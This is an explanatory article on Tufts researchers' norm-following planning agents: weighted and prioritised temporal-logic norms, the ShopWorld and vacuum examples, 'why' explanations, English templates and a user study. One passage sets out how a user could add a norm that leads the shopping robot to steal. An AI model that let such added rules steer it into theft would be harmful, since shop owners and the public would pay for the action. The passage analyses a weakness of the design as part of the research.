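# Robots that explain and justify norm-based decisions: the work of Matthias Scheutz's lab

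## The lab's project, and how its robot decides when rules conflict

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory built software agents that follow explicit social and moral rules, choose which rule to break when they cannot keep them all, and answer questions in English about the choice. Matthias Scheutz leads the laboratory and has worked on human-robot interaction for several decades, according to Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024). Daniel Kasenberg, who began a doctorate under Scheutz in 2015, is the first author of most of the papers. The "robot" in this work is a program acting in a small simulated world. In 2021, the lab still listed moving to a physical robot as future work.

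Kasenberg, Ravenna Thielstrom and Scheutz set out three long-term aims in their slides for *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, a talk at a 2020 planning conference. An agent should learn human-readable objectives from language and from watching behaviour. It should act competently on those objectives even when they conflict. It should also explain its behaviour to human teammates in terms of those objectives, so that people can correct the objectives if necessary. The third aim depends on the second, because an honest explanation of a choice has to describe how the agent made it.

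### Norms, conflicts and two formal tools

A norm is a standard of behaviour that people follow and expect others to follow. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, use coffee to distinguish norms from widespread preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do, so this is only a preference. Queueing to order the coffee is a norm, because people do demand that of each other. In the lab's programs, a norm is just a rule written in logic with a number for its importance. The calculation does not depend on whether anybody follows the rule or insists on it.

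A norm conflict is a situation in which the robot cannot satisfy all its norms together. A person faces one if they have promised to be home by six and come upon an injured cyclist at ten to six. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, defines the term strictly, as a case where the agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms at once.

To compute anything about such cases, the lab needed a model of the world and a language for the rules. The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. For example, from the state "at home", a commuter's action "walk to the station" might lead to a waiting train nine times in ten and to an empty platform otherwise. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the commuter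 got there. The lab left out the reward function that most MDPs include, which gives the agent a number for each step to add up and maximise.

The language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators for time to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "next" and U for "until". "Phones stay off until the plane has landed" becomes *phoneOff* U *landed*. Such a formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states, so it can express rules that depend on the order of events or on what happened earlier, which can't be checked from a single state.

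### Why neither deontic logic nor rewards would do

Philosophers already had a logic of obligation and permission, called deontic logic, but it handles conflicts badly. Suppose two acts are each obligatory and cannot both be done. On standard principles, doing both is then obligatory. Since doing both is impossible, it logically implies everything, and whatever an obligation implies is also obligatory. A single conflict therefore makes everything obligatory, including theft. Logicians call this normative explosion, and they can block it only by weakening some principle that had seemed self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

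In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) handled conflicts without changing the rules of inference. Their agent worked out how best to satisfy its norms in a given situation and treated the norms it could still keep as the ones to obey. They also objected that most work in the logical tradition assumes the results of actions are certain.

Reward functions handle uncertainty well. But Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that an agent trained on rewards has no explicit norms, so it cannot cite one when someone objects to what it did, or tell which normative alternatives it had. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) had already argued against inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

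In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) then simulated a care robot that should help a patient if and only if the patient's most recent signal was one of consent. The patient signals only now and then, so the robot has to remember the last signal. Over 500 trials, an agent that learned its reward function from correct demonstrations did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps. The set-up guaranteed a poor result because the learned reward could depend only on the state of the simulated world, which did not include the patient's current wish. Adding the wish to the state could fix this, but Kasenberg and colleagues argued that designers cannot know in advance which facts about the past a future norm will make relevant. That is a good argument for a robot in open-ended social life and a weaker one for a robot with a narrow job. They also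 granted that a recurrent neural network could in principle supply the missing memory, though it would be harder to interpret.

### Suspending a norm at a price

The 2018 method models the world as an MDP and represents each norm as an LTL formula with a positive weight. Software translates each formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of internal states and moves between them at each time step according to the state of the world. The robot uses the automaton as its memory for that norm. For the rule about phones, the automaton only needs to record whether the plane has landed and whether anyone has already switched on a phone.

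If the robot could only obey or disobey, a conflict would leave it helpless. Every plan would have the same zero probability of keeping all the norms, and no plan would look better than another. So Kasenberg and Scheutz added a second choice to each action. At every time step the robot either keeps or suspends each norm. When it suspends one, that norm's automaton stays where it was, as though the moment had never happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The total is the violation cost:

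violation cost = sum over time steps *t* of γ^*t* × (weights of the norms suspended at *t*)

The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, shrinks later penalties. Without it, suspending a norm forever would add up to an infinite penalty, and the robot could not compare two plans that did so.

Planning then takes place in an enlarged MDP, the product of the original world with all the automata. Each product state records where the robot is and how it stands with every norm. The algorithm runs once, before the robot moves. It first finds the regions of this product where the robot can remain forever while every automaton keeps running acceptably, given the suspensions. It then finds the lowest-cost way into and through those regions using value iteration, a standard procedure that re-estimates the least expected cost from each state until the estimates settle. After each step, the robot reviews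 its history and recalculates which pattern of past suspensions would account for events at the lowest cost, so it doesn't keep following a plan that no longer fits after an unlucky outcome.

### The vacuum cleaner

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a two-room home. The robot has a limited battery, which it can recharge at a dock, and limited "health", which it cannot restore. A simulated human changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each time step and, in most of the scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. The robot has up to four norms.

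| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean at all times | 1 |
| Avoid damage to itself | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or let them come to injury | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to a human who is speaking | 5 |

Even the cleaning norm alone creates a kind of conflict, because the human keeps making messes and the robot's battery runs down. If the robot never stopped to recharge, it would soon be unable to clean at all. It therefore vacuums for as long as it can and then docks, temporarily suspending the norm so that it can clean again later.

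The second scenario adds a puddle of water and the norm against self-damage. Vacuuming the puddle would damage the robot, but the water evaporates by itself in three time steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning norm three times. With γ at 0.99, the total penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for vacuuming at once. The robot therefore waits, and if the human makes a mess next door in the meantime, it cleans that up.

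Broken glass is a harder case because it damages the robot that vacuums it, injures the human who walks in on it, and never evaporates. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries a penalty of 5,001, which is 1 for the dirty room plus 40,000 × 0.125 for the chance that the human enters. Vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums the glass even though this damages it. The weights also imply that a 0.5 per cent chance of injuring a human (40,000 × 0.005 = 200) counts exactly as much as certain damage to the robot.

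In the last scenario the robot can warn the human about the glass, but the human is on the phone. Reaching the human takes one step, and the probability that the call is still going on by then is 0.8, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot can leave the glass on the floor for good. This suspends the cleaning norm at every future step and costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor.

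That verdict depends on the discount factor as much as on the norms. With the situation and the importance of the four norms unchanged, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 changes the sum to 3.98 + 200 = 203.98, which makes vacuuming the preferred action. Kasenberg and Scheutz called it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They also saw faults in the alternatives. Planning over a fixed number of steps is similarly short-sighted, and minimising the average penalty per step over an endless future would give any temporary violation no weight.

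Kasenberg reported that the results in every simulated domain matched the researchers' intuition about the right behaviour. The same researchers had chosen the weights, so the scenarios are evidence that the algorithm correctly carries out a given ranking of norms, but not that other people would accept the ranking.

### Priorities, and a robot in a shop

By 2020 the lab had changed the planner in three ways. First, in the paper that went with the conference talk, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) restricted the rules to formulas whose violation or satisfaction an observer could confirm after finitely many steps. For example, an observer can confirm that a robot has violated "never leave without paying" or satisfied "eventually leave with the watch", and both rules need only simple automata. Second, they counted a violation once, however long it lasted, and dropped the discount from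 the sum that the planner optimises. Third, they gave each norm a priority as well as a weight.

No number of lower-priority violations outweighs a single violation of higher priority. Among norms of equal priority, violations are still compared by weight, so enough small ones can outweigh a larger one. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) gives the example of a party, where forgetting a guest's name is a small wrong and killing the guest is a grave one. No number of forgotten names would make the killing the better option. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that large weights could have the same effect if the weight of the graver norm exceeded the sum of all the lesser ones. But whoever writes the rules may not know how many objects the robot will meet, and so cannot know how large that sum might grow.

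Their standing example is ShopWorld. A robot goes to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. Its owner wants both, and it has money for either one alone. It can pick up an object, put it down, buy it or leave the store. The lab wrote the robot's two rules in violation enumeration language (VEL), its extension of LTL that speaks of objects and can count how many objects a rule is broken for. With "Each *x*" standing for the lab's counting symbol, they are:

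- Each *x*. F(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*(*x*)): leave the store holding as many of the objects as possible.
- Each *x*. G¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*(*x*) ∧ ¬*bought*(*x*)): never leave the store holding an object you have not bought.

The first has priority 0 and the second priority 1, and both have weight 1. The robot's options then compare as follows.

| Course of action | Objects stolen (priority 1) | Objects not brought home (priority 0) |
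|---|---|---|
| Buy one, leave the other | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one, steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

The planner compares the theft column first and uses the other only to break ties, so the robot buys one object and leaves. Buying the watch would have served equally well, but the lab supposes that the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind. The planner rules out stealing the watch only because the rule against theft has the higher priority. If the two rules had the same priority, with the same weights of 1, the planner would have rated stealing the watch and leaving it behind as equally bad.

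The new scheme also has drawbacks. Under the 2020 way of counting, the vacuum cleaner's norm "keep all rooms clean at all times" would be useless, because the first mess would break it permanently and cleaning up afterwards would make no difference. A designer would instead have to write that every mess is eventually gone, and perhaps add a small penalty for each time step at the lowest priority, which Kasenberg and colleagues suggest for keeping plans short. Strict priorities are also awkward when outcomes are uncertain. The planner compares expected violations, so even a slight reduction in the chance of a high-priority violation justifies breaking every lower norm. This problem does not arise in ShopWorld, where nothing is left to chance.

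### What the planner needs from its designers

In the planning papers, the designer supplies the norms and their weights, but the lab had begun work on learning them from behaviour before 2018. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) presents a program that inferred LTL formulas from recorded behaviour. It combined and mutated candidate formulas, favouring short ones that the demonstrator violated much less than an agent acting at random would. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, also by Kasenberg and Scheutz, describes a companion algorithm that takes the norms as given and looks for the weights under which the best plan would most resemble what the demonstrator did. In 2018 the lab had not yet combined the two. The first program returned a list of rival formulas from which to pick one, and learning a whole set of norms along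 with their weights remained future work. Research on inferring formulas continues, for instance in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026).

Computation is the tighter constraint. The product world multiplies the states of the original world by the states of every automaton. In the 2018 version, each action also comes with a choice to keep or suspend each norm, so four norms make 16 combinations and twenty make more than a million. The 2020 planner drops those choices, but its running time is still exponential in the number of rules. The counting device in VEL creates a separate rule for each object, so ten objects in the shop would turn two rules into twenty. With only two states per automaton, twenty rules could mean a million versions of each state of the shop. In his slides, Kasenberg calls the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

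People have a great many norms, but most seem to apply only in particular settings. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the answers were specific to a single scene. A robot that recognised its surroundings could therefore load only the short list of norms it needed there. Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed a similar remedy in 2018, but their planner cannot do this.

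It also assumes that the robot knows the exact probabilities of its world and can always observe its current state. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't need the first assumption, and more recent work on norm-following has used such agents. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) presents one, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which cites the Tufts papers, discusses another.

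## How the robot answers a "why" question

The robot's owner may ask why it came home with the glasses but no watch. The algorithm in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (2020) answers such questions by planning a second time. Each question has the form "why ψ?", where ψ (psi) is a temporal logic statement about what the robot did. The algorithm looks for the best course of action that would have made ψ false. If that course would have broken the robot's norms at least as badly as the real one did, the robot has a justification.

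Since ψ can be almost any formula, a person can ask about a single action, an omission, or the order of events. Kasenberg and colleagues restrict questions, like rules, to formulas that are safe (every violation can be detected after finitely many steps) or co-safe (every satisfaction can be detected after finitely many steps). The negation of a safe formula is co-safe, and vice versa, so the planner can always work with "not ψ" too.

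### The three steps

1. The robot checks whether ψ is true of its actual trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that it went through. If not, the question has a false premise, and the robot returns the facts that show this.
2. The robot plans with "not ψ" as its only norm. This sets aside everything else, including the rule against theft, so any means of making ψ false will do. If there is none, the robot reports that the alternative was impossible.
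3. The robot restores its norms and adds "not ψ" as a temporary one, with a higher priority than all the others. It plans again and compares the resulting alternative trajectory with the real one.

Step 3 gives the temporary norm top priority so that it outranks the original norms. In ShopWorld the rule against theft has priority 1, so the temporary norm gets priority 2, and the planner will include a theft if there is no other way to make ψ false. It will not include more thefts than necessary, because the original norms still decide among the plans that remain. The robot never carries out the resulting plan.

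Step 3 would be misleading without step 2. If nothing could make ψ false, every plan would break the temporary norm equally, and the planner would fall back on the original norms. It could then return the same plan the robot had followed, and the robot would be comparing that plan with itself.

### Four questions in the shop

In the formulas below, ∀*x* means "for every object *x*" and ∃*x* means "for at least one object *x*".

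| Question | ψ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | ∀*x*. G¬*bought*(*x*) | False premise |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | ∃*x*. G¬*bought*(*x*) | Impossible to do otherwise |
| Why did you buy the glasses? | F *bought*(*glasses*) | An equally good alternative |
| Why did you not leave the store while holding everything? | ∃*x*. G¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*(*x*)) | A worse alternative |

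The first question fails at step 1. It presupposes that the robot never bought any object, but after the second action, the robot had bought the glasses.

The second question passes step 1 because the robot never bought one of the objects, the watch. At step 2 the planner looks for a way to buy both objects and finds none, since the robot can afford only one. Permission to steal doesn't help, because stealing the watch doesn't count as buying it.

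Stealing does help the robot hold everything, which is why the last question reaches step 3. Kasenberg and colleagues report an alternative trajectory in which the robot picks up both objects, buys the watch and leaves. It then has both objects but has stolen one, which its priorities rank as worse than leaving one behind. Stealing both objects would also have made ψ false, but the planner rejects that plan because the second theft is unnecessary.

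The 2020 paper prints the formula for this question with "for every" instead of "for at least one", which changes the question to why the robot left with nothing. The robot did leave with the glasses, so answering that question would end at step 1. The 2021 article by Arnold and colleagues has the correct formula.

The alternative is also odd because in it the robot buys the watch and steals the glasses, when it actually bought the glasses. Buying the glasses and stealing the watch would have been exactly as bad and much closer to what happened. The algorithm does not favour alternatives that resemble the real trajectory, but adding another temporary norm at the lowest priority could probably make it do so.

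When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot can show only that no alternative was better, because the best alternative, buying the watch, is exactly as good by its norms. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the planner chooses arbitrarily among equally good actions, so the truthful answer is that the robot's norms did not favour the glasses over the watch. An owner who preferred the watch would learn from this that the robot needs another rule.

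### Choosing the comparison

A "why" question usually leaves the alternative open. For example, "Why did you not leave with everything?" does not specify how the robot should have done so. Arnold and colleagues argue that the robot can't reasonably list every possible trajectory and explain what was wrong with each, so it should pick the one that violates its norms least. This is also logically the strongest choice, because if the best trajectory without ψ is no better than the real one, then no trajectory without ψ is better. Comparison with a bad alternative, such as stealing both objects, would not show this.

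Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, handles the open question, which names no alternative, differently. The agents choose among plans according to their beliefs, desires and preferences. When asked an open question, the program finds all the valid alternatives and combines the reasons against each. For example, an agent that fetches its own staff card to get kitchen coffee might have to explain both why it did not borrow a colleague's card and why it did not go to the coffee shop. The answer is longer but more likely to cover whatever the asker had in mind. The Tufts robot, by contrast, leaves the asker to raise the other alternatives in further questions.

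Sometimes the asker names the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) criticised the lab's 2019 work for answering questions like "why A?" but not "why A rather than B?". It also objected that the lab did not construct alternative plans to compare with the original, but the 2020 algorithm does. The first criticism still partly applies to that algorithm. To answer "Why the glasses rather than the watch?", the robot needs a plan in which it eventually buys the watch and never buys the glasses. That condition mixes "eventually" with "never" and is neither safe nor co-safe. A person could avoid this problem by asking why the robot did not buy the watch first, since ¬*bought*(*glasses*) U *bought*(*watch*) is co-safe. Adding two temporary norms instead of one would also work, and would be a small change.

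The robot's real trajectory was already the best by its own norms, so the alternative trajectory can only tie with it or do worse. Questioning the robot can therefore reveal that its norms are wrong or incomplete, but the robot will never discover that it planned badly. This is harmless as long as the planner always finds the best plan. The 2021 work on model restrictions used planners that aren't guaranteed to do so. Like the lab's work, it turned each question into a constraint and planned again, and on the harder test problems many of the new plans were better than the originals. A robot with such a planner would need to be able to answer that the alternative was better.

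### The smallest proof of a violation

To compare two trajectories, the robot has to establish which norms each one breaks. Kasenberg and colleagues look for the shortest proof of each violation, which they call minimal evidence. This is the smallest set of facts about the trajectory, each tied to a time step, that proves the violation regardless of what else was true.

In their example, a shop has a single item, and a robot with no money simply leaves. Someone asks why it did not leave with the item. It could have done so only by picking the item up and walking out. Three facts at time step 2, all of them necessary, prove that this would be theft: the robot has left the store, is holding the item, and has not bought it. The robot's actual trajectory broke a different rule, the one about bringing the item home. The proof is that the robot was not holding the item at step 0 or at step 1, when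 the run ended.

Evidence from a single moment is enough to prove that a robot broke a prohibition, but proving that it never achieved a goal requires a fact for every time step. If a robot wandered round the shop for a thousand steps without achieving its goal, even the minimal evidence would contain a thousand facts. The definition also assumes that the listener understands the rule perfectly and lacks only the facts of the case. The 2020 system stored this evidence in memory but did not use it in its replies.

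### What "impossible" leaves out

An owner who hears that buying everything was impossible will probably ask why, and the robot has no answer. The planner has found that no plan exists, but not which feature of the world is responsible. Kasenberg and colleagues describe reasoning about such causes as "conspicuously absent" from their algorithm. Other planning researchers have found the same gap. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) observes that formal proofs that a problem has no solution do little to help people understand why.

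One remedy is to look for the smallest conflict. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) search for a minimal unsolvable subset, which is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one would make the rest achievable. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match conflict because both fall in the evening, so the subset excludes shopping. Their method also accepts goals in temporal logic. Applied to ShopWorld, it would find that the robot could buy the glasses or the watch but not both. That is more informative than "impossible", but it still leaves out the money. To include it, the robot would have to vary the facts as well as the goals, and find that with more money it could have bought both.

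### Has the robot considered everything?

"It was impossible" and "every alternative was worse" are both claims about all the robot's options. An earlier paper from the lab, *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018), gives reason to be careful with such claims. It describes a person standing in the cockpit of a train that has lost its brakes and is about to kill five railway workers. A switch would send the train onto another track, where there is one person, and the junction is ten seconds away. Unlike in the familiar trolley problem, the cockpit is full of other buttons and levers, and one of them might save everybody.

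Scheutz and his colleagues use the term "moral quasi-dilemma" for a situation in which every option the agent knows of breaks some moral requirement, and the agent doesn't know whether a better option exists. The agent can be certain only if it finds a better option or checks every possible plan and finds that none works, and checking every plan is rarely feasible. Sometimes the agent would have to act to learn more, for example by pulling a lever to find out what it does, and that might make things worse. The researchers recommend that the agent search for as long as it safely can, then stop in time to carry out the least bad plan it has found.

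The paper is about how to act, but we can infer something from it about explanation. If a robot in the cockpit diverted the train, it could honestly claim only that it had found nothing better in ten seconds, not that every alternative was worse. The Tufts planner avoids this problem because its worlds are small enough to search completely, and the 2018 paper cites the lab's own planner as an example of such a system. Even so, "impossible" in ShopWorld means impossible for a robot that can only pick up, put down, buy and leave. A human shopper might ask the shop to reserve the watch and come back with more money.

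This already happens in systems that solve larger problems. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies, with a penalty for each violation. It answers questions much as the Tufts robot does, by imposing the opposite of the decision in question and solving again. One question was why a nurse, Howard, did not have the day shift on 8 February. When the program forced Howard into that shift, the solver could not complete its search, so the program stopped it after five seconds and took the latest schedule it had found. That schedule gave another nurse, Yanni, a night shift she did not want. The program then reported, without proof, that "all possible schedules would violate policies". A note at the end covers the possibility that other schedules might violate different policies,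 but not that one might violate none.

The same uncertainty appeared in the 2021 experiments on model restrictions. The researchers added up to twelve constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 planning problems. In 10 of the 30, the planner could no longer find a plan within five minutes even before the twelfth constraint was added. A time-out doesn't show whether a problem has no solution or is just hard. In a larger world, a robot would often be able to say truthfully only "I found no acceptable alternative in the time I had," which is a weaker answer than the Tufts robot gives.

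### Chance and unknown worlds

The algorithm also works only in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, although the planner can handle probabilities. Step 3 compares the real trajectory with a single alternative. When chance is involved, a plan can lead to many trajectories, and it isn't obvious which the robot should cite. In their conference slides, Kasenberg and colleagues list representing several trajectories, or a probability distribution, as future work.

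Bad luck makes this worse. Suppose a hospital robot carrying medicine takes the lift because the lift works nine days in ten, but today it gets stuck. The decision was good, but the robot broke a norm that it would have kept by taking the stairs. If the robot compared the two trajectories, it would seem to have chosen wrongly. A fair explanation would have to compare what the robot could expect from each option when it chose. Arnold and colleagues consider it crucial for use on a physical robot that the planner no longer require a deterministic world or complete knowledge of its surroundings.

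Later methods relax some of these restrictions. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) explain the behaviour of teams of agents that have learned by trial and error in environments where outcomes are partly random. A user can ask why two robots don't clear an obstacle before one of them fights a fire alone. The program builds a model from samples of the team's behaviour and checks whether the requested sequence ever occurs in it. If not, it gives a reason, such as a task that needs two robots. The Tufts algorithm gives no such reason when it reports that something was impossible. Boggess, Kraus and Feng concede that the team might still perform a sequence missing from the samples, and they claim infeasibility only with high probability. Their explanations concern tasks rather than norms.

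Neufeld and van Berkel's *Normative Narrator* (2026) is closer to the lab's subject. Their agent is a simulated taxi that learns from rewards and does not know the probabilities of its world. A separate module, the narrator, stores the norms, and identifies and counts those that each available action would violate. The taxi may choose only among the actions with the fewest violations. If several remain and all violate norms, the narrator uses a ranking of the values behind the norms.

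In one of the lab's examples, a passenger asks to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, and the taxi goes west towards a shelter. Going west breaks the taxi's duty to its passenger, but going east or north would break its obligation to head for safety. Each option involves the same number of violations, so the taxi chooses west because safety ranks above duty. It explains the choice by giving the facts, the norms that apply, the violations each action involves and the ranking that decided the matter. Over 100 test runs, the norms reduced the taxi's failures to head for safety in an emergency from an average of 6.97 per run to zero, but they also reduced the share of passengers it delivered from 98 to 55 per cent.

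This approach removes the need for a deterministic world with known probabilities, although the designer must still supply rules for immediate effects, such as where a move north will take the taxi. It eases the problem of incomplete search, because a taxi has few actions at any moment and the narrator checks them all. Bad luck later in the journey doesn't affect the verdict. The ranking of values can break some ties that the Tufts robot would settle arbitrarily, but not the one between the glasses and the watch, because both choices fall short of the same norm.

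The narrator, however, explains only one action at a time. Suppose someone asks the robot in the shop why it paid for the glasses it was holding. Putting them back would have broken no rule at that moment, so a count of immediate violations gives no reason to prefer paying. The robot paid so that it could later leave with the glasses without stealing them. The Tufts algorithm can produce that explanation because it compares whole trajectories. Neufeld and van Berkel leave explanations that extend over time to future work, including why an agent might break a norm now to avoid breaking more later.

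## Turning the answer into English, and testing it on people

The planner's answers are formulas and lists of actions, which few shoppers could read. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes software that turns them into English. Each kind of answer has its own template sentence. If the alternative was impossible, for example, the reply begins "It was impossible for me to". Translating the formulas into clauses that fit the templates is harder.

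### From formula to sentence

In the 2019 version, the rule against theft is Each *x*. G¬(*leave* ∧ *holding*(*x*) ∧ ¬*bought*(*x*)), where *leave* means leaving the store. The program translates it in five steps.

1. It replaces the counting symbol with "for every": ∀*x*. G¬(*leave* ∧ *holding*(*x*) ∧ ¬*bought*(*x*)).
2. It moves the negation to the front. "For every object, this is always false" becomes "there is no object for which this is ever true": ¬∃*x*. F(*leave* ∧ *holding*(*x*) ∧ ¬*bought*(*x*)).
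3. It combines the three conditions in the brackets into one clause, leaving the negation outside for now.
4. It replaces the variable with a noun phrase, which gives "I eventually leave the store while holding any thing which I have not bought".
5. It drops "eventually", which English speakers usually leave out, and applies the negation to the main verb. The clause now begins "I do not leave the store" and is otherwise unchanged.

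When the robot lists its rules, it adds "must" and tidies the wording: "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought."

The third step takes the most work. The program sorts the conditions, putting positive ones before negative ones and actions before states. *Leave* comes first, so it supplies the main verb. *Holding* becomes a "while" phrase, and *not bought*, which concerns the same object, becomes a "which" clause. In a different order, the main verb might have been "have bought", with the leaving in a subordinate clause.

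The method handles only a small part of VEL. A formula may contain one temporal operator, either "always" or "eventually", applied to a list of conditions joined by "and". The program can negate the whole list or single conditions, but at least one condition must be positive. Each condition can mention only one unspecified object or person, so "Bob injures nobody" is allowed and "nobody injures anybody" is not. The designer must also supply an English phrase for every predicate, such as "I am holding *x*".

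These limits exclude "or", "next" and "until", so although the planner could work out why the robot did not buy the watch first, the language software could not express the question. Kasenberg and colleagues thought adding "or" would be fairly easy, but they doubted that every VEL formula has a coherent English equivalent. A current language model could probably phrase many more formulas, but someone would have to check that each sentence matched its formula.

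Even the rule-based translation loses information. The robot's other rule is to bring home as many objects as possible, but after the first step it becomes "I must leave the store while holding everything". An owner would not learn from this that one object is better than none. Kasenberg and colleagues dropped the count deliberately because they judged that keeping it would make the sentences needlessly complex. The robot's list of rules also leaves out which rule has priority.

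One of the templates can be misleading too. Whenever the alternative is worse, the robot replies that it would have broken "more important rules". If the owner asked why the robot bought anything at all, the robot would give this reply even though no more important rule was involved. Leaving with nothing would have been worse only because it would have broken the same rule for two objects instead of one.

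### Follow-up questions and changes to the rules

The owner can correct that impression by asking for more detail. If the question is why the robot did not leave with everything, its first reply is only that it could have done so but would have broken more important rules. The owner can then ask three further questions:

- **How would you have done that?** The robot lists the actions in the alternative trajectory.
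- **What rules would you have broken?** It answers that it would have left with glasses it had not bought.
- **How would that have been worse?** It replies that taking the glasses without buying them is worse than leaving without the watch.

The explanation stops there. The designer ranked theft above an incomplete shopping trip, and the robot has no reason to offer for that ranking.

A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), added a parser that turns English questions and commands into logic. The paper also let the user change the norms. "You must not leave the store" adds a norm, and "You may leave the store" removes it. The robot applies new norms to its past actions, so after the user forbids it to leave the store, it lists its earlier departure as a violation.

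A user can also try out a change before making it. In the paper's example, the user asks the robot to suppose that it did not have to leave with everything. The robot plans again and reports that it would simply have left the store, without breaking any rules. If the user then says "Make it so", the robot adopts the change.

The system accepts such changes from anyone. Because some users might be malicious, Kasenberg and colleagues suggested letting only trusted people remove norms, and perhaps making some moral norms permanent. Permanent norms would not be enough, because the system ranks each new norm above all the existing ones. A thief could leave the rule against stealing in place and tell the robot that it must leave the store holding both objects. Since the robot can afford only one, it would steal the other. Kasenberg and colleagues proposed that a future version show the user what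 it would do with the new norm at different priorities and ask which was best. This would help a user who had not foreseen the theft, but it would not stop someone who intended it.

### The experiment

To test the English answers, Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A technical fault cost them one person's data, which left 89. Each participant read five transcripts of a conversation between a human and the shopping robot. With each transcript, they rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale:

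- Intelligibility: "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate."
- Mental model: "I understand how the robot makes decisions."
- Trust: "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way."

The study had three conditions. In the first, the transcripts contained the full system's answers, including the follow-ups. In the second, they contained vague replies that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", which didn't specify the alternative or the rules. In the third, the answers had the same content as the full system's but translated the logic literally, so that one rule became "always not leave the store and holding the glasses and not bought the glasses".

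| Rating | Effect of condition | Full system against literal version | Full system against vague version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Mental model | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| Trust | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

The F statistic compares the differences between the groups with the variation within them. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the condition made no difference. The full system received higher ratings in every comparison, and the two simpler versions did not differ significantly from each other. The condition accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in mental-model ratings but only 12 per cent in trust ratings.

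Kasenberg and colleagues predicted that the full system would earn more trust than both of the others. They reported that the study confirmed this, but it did not, because the comparison with the vague version missed the usual .05 threshold for significance. With about 30 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between those two versions. In their 2020 planning paper, they correctly described the result as an advantage over one of the two other versions.

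The version that the full system clearly beat on trust was also a weak baseline. In the printed example, the robot explains why it did not leave with everything by saying that it could have made the statement "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing" false. It should have said "true", since leaving with everything would have made the statement true. If participants read the sentence as printed, some of their confusion may have come from this mistake rather than the literal style.

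The vague version's replies lacked the rules, the alternative actions and the follow-up answers, so the study can't show which of these made the difference. The 2020 paper also warns that the study does not support the explanation algorithm itself. All three versions used the same algorithm and differed mainly in how they put its results into words. The study did not compare it with another way of choosing what to explain.

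The ratings also measured only how well people felt they understood the robot. Predicting what it would do in a new shop with different prices would have been a stricter test of their understanding. Participants only read transcripts, in which the robot always had sensible norms and followed them as well as it could. Good explanations should make people trust a robot less if it ranks its owner's wishes above honesty, but this study could not test that.

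### Physical robots that refuse

In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) used physical robots running DIARC, the lab's software architecture, which combines language understanding, reasoning, action and speech. The robots explained why they would not follow an instruction, rather than justifying actions they had already completed. They drew their replies from chains of if-then rules, not from the ShopWorld planner.

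Before carrying out an instruction, the robot considers four matters in turn:

1. whether the speaker has the authority to give it
2. whether the robot is able to do it
3. whether it has permission or an obligation to do it
4. whether doing it would break a norm.

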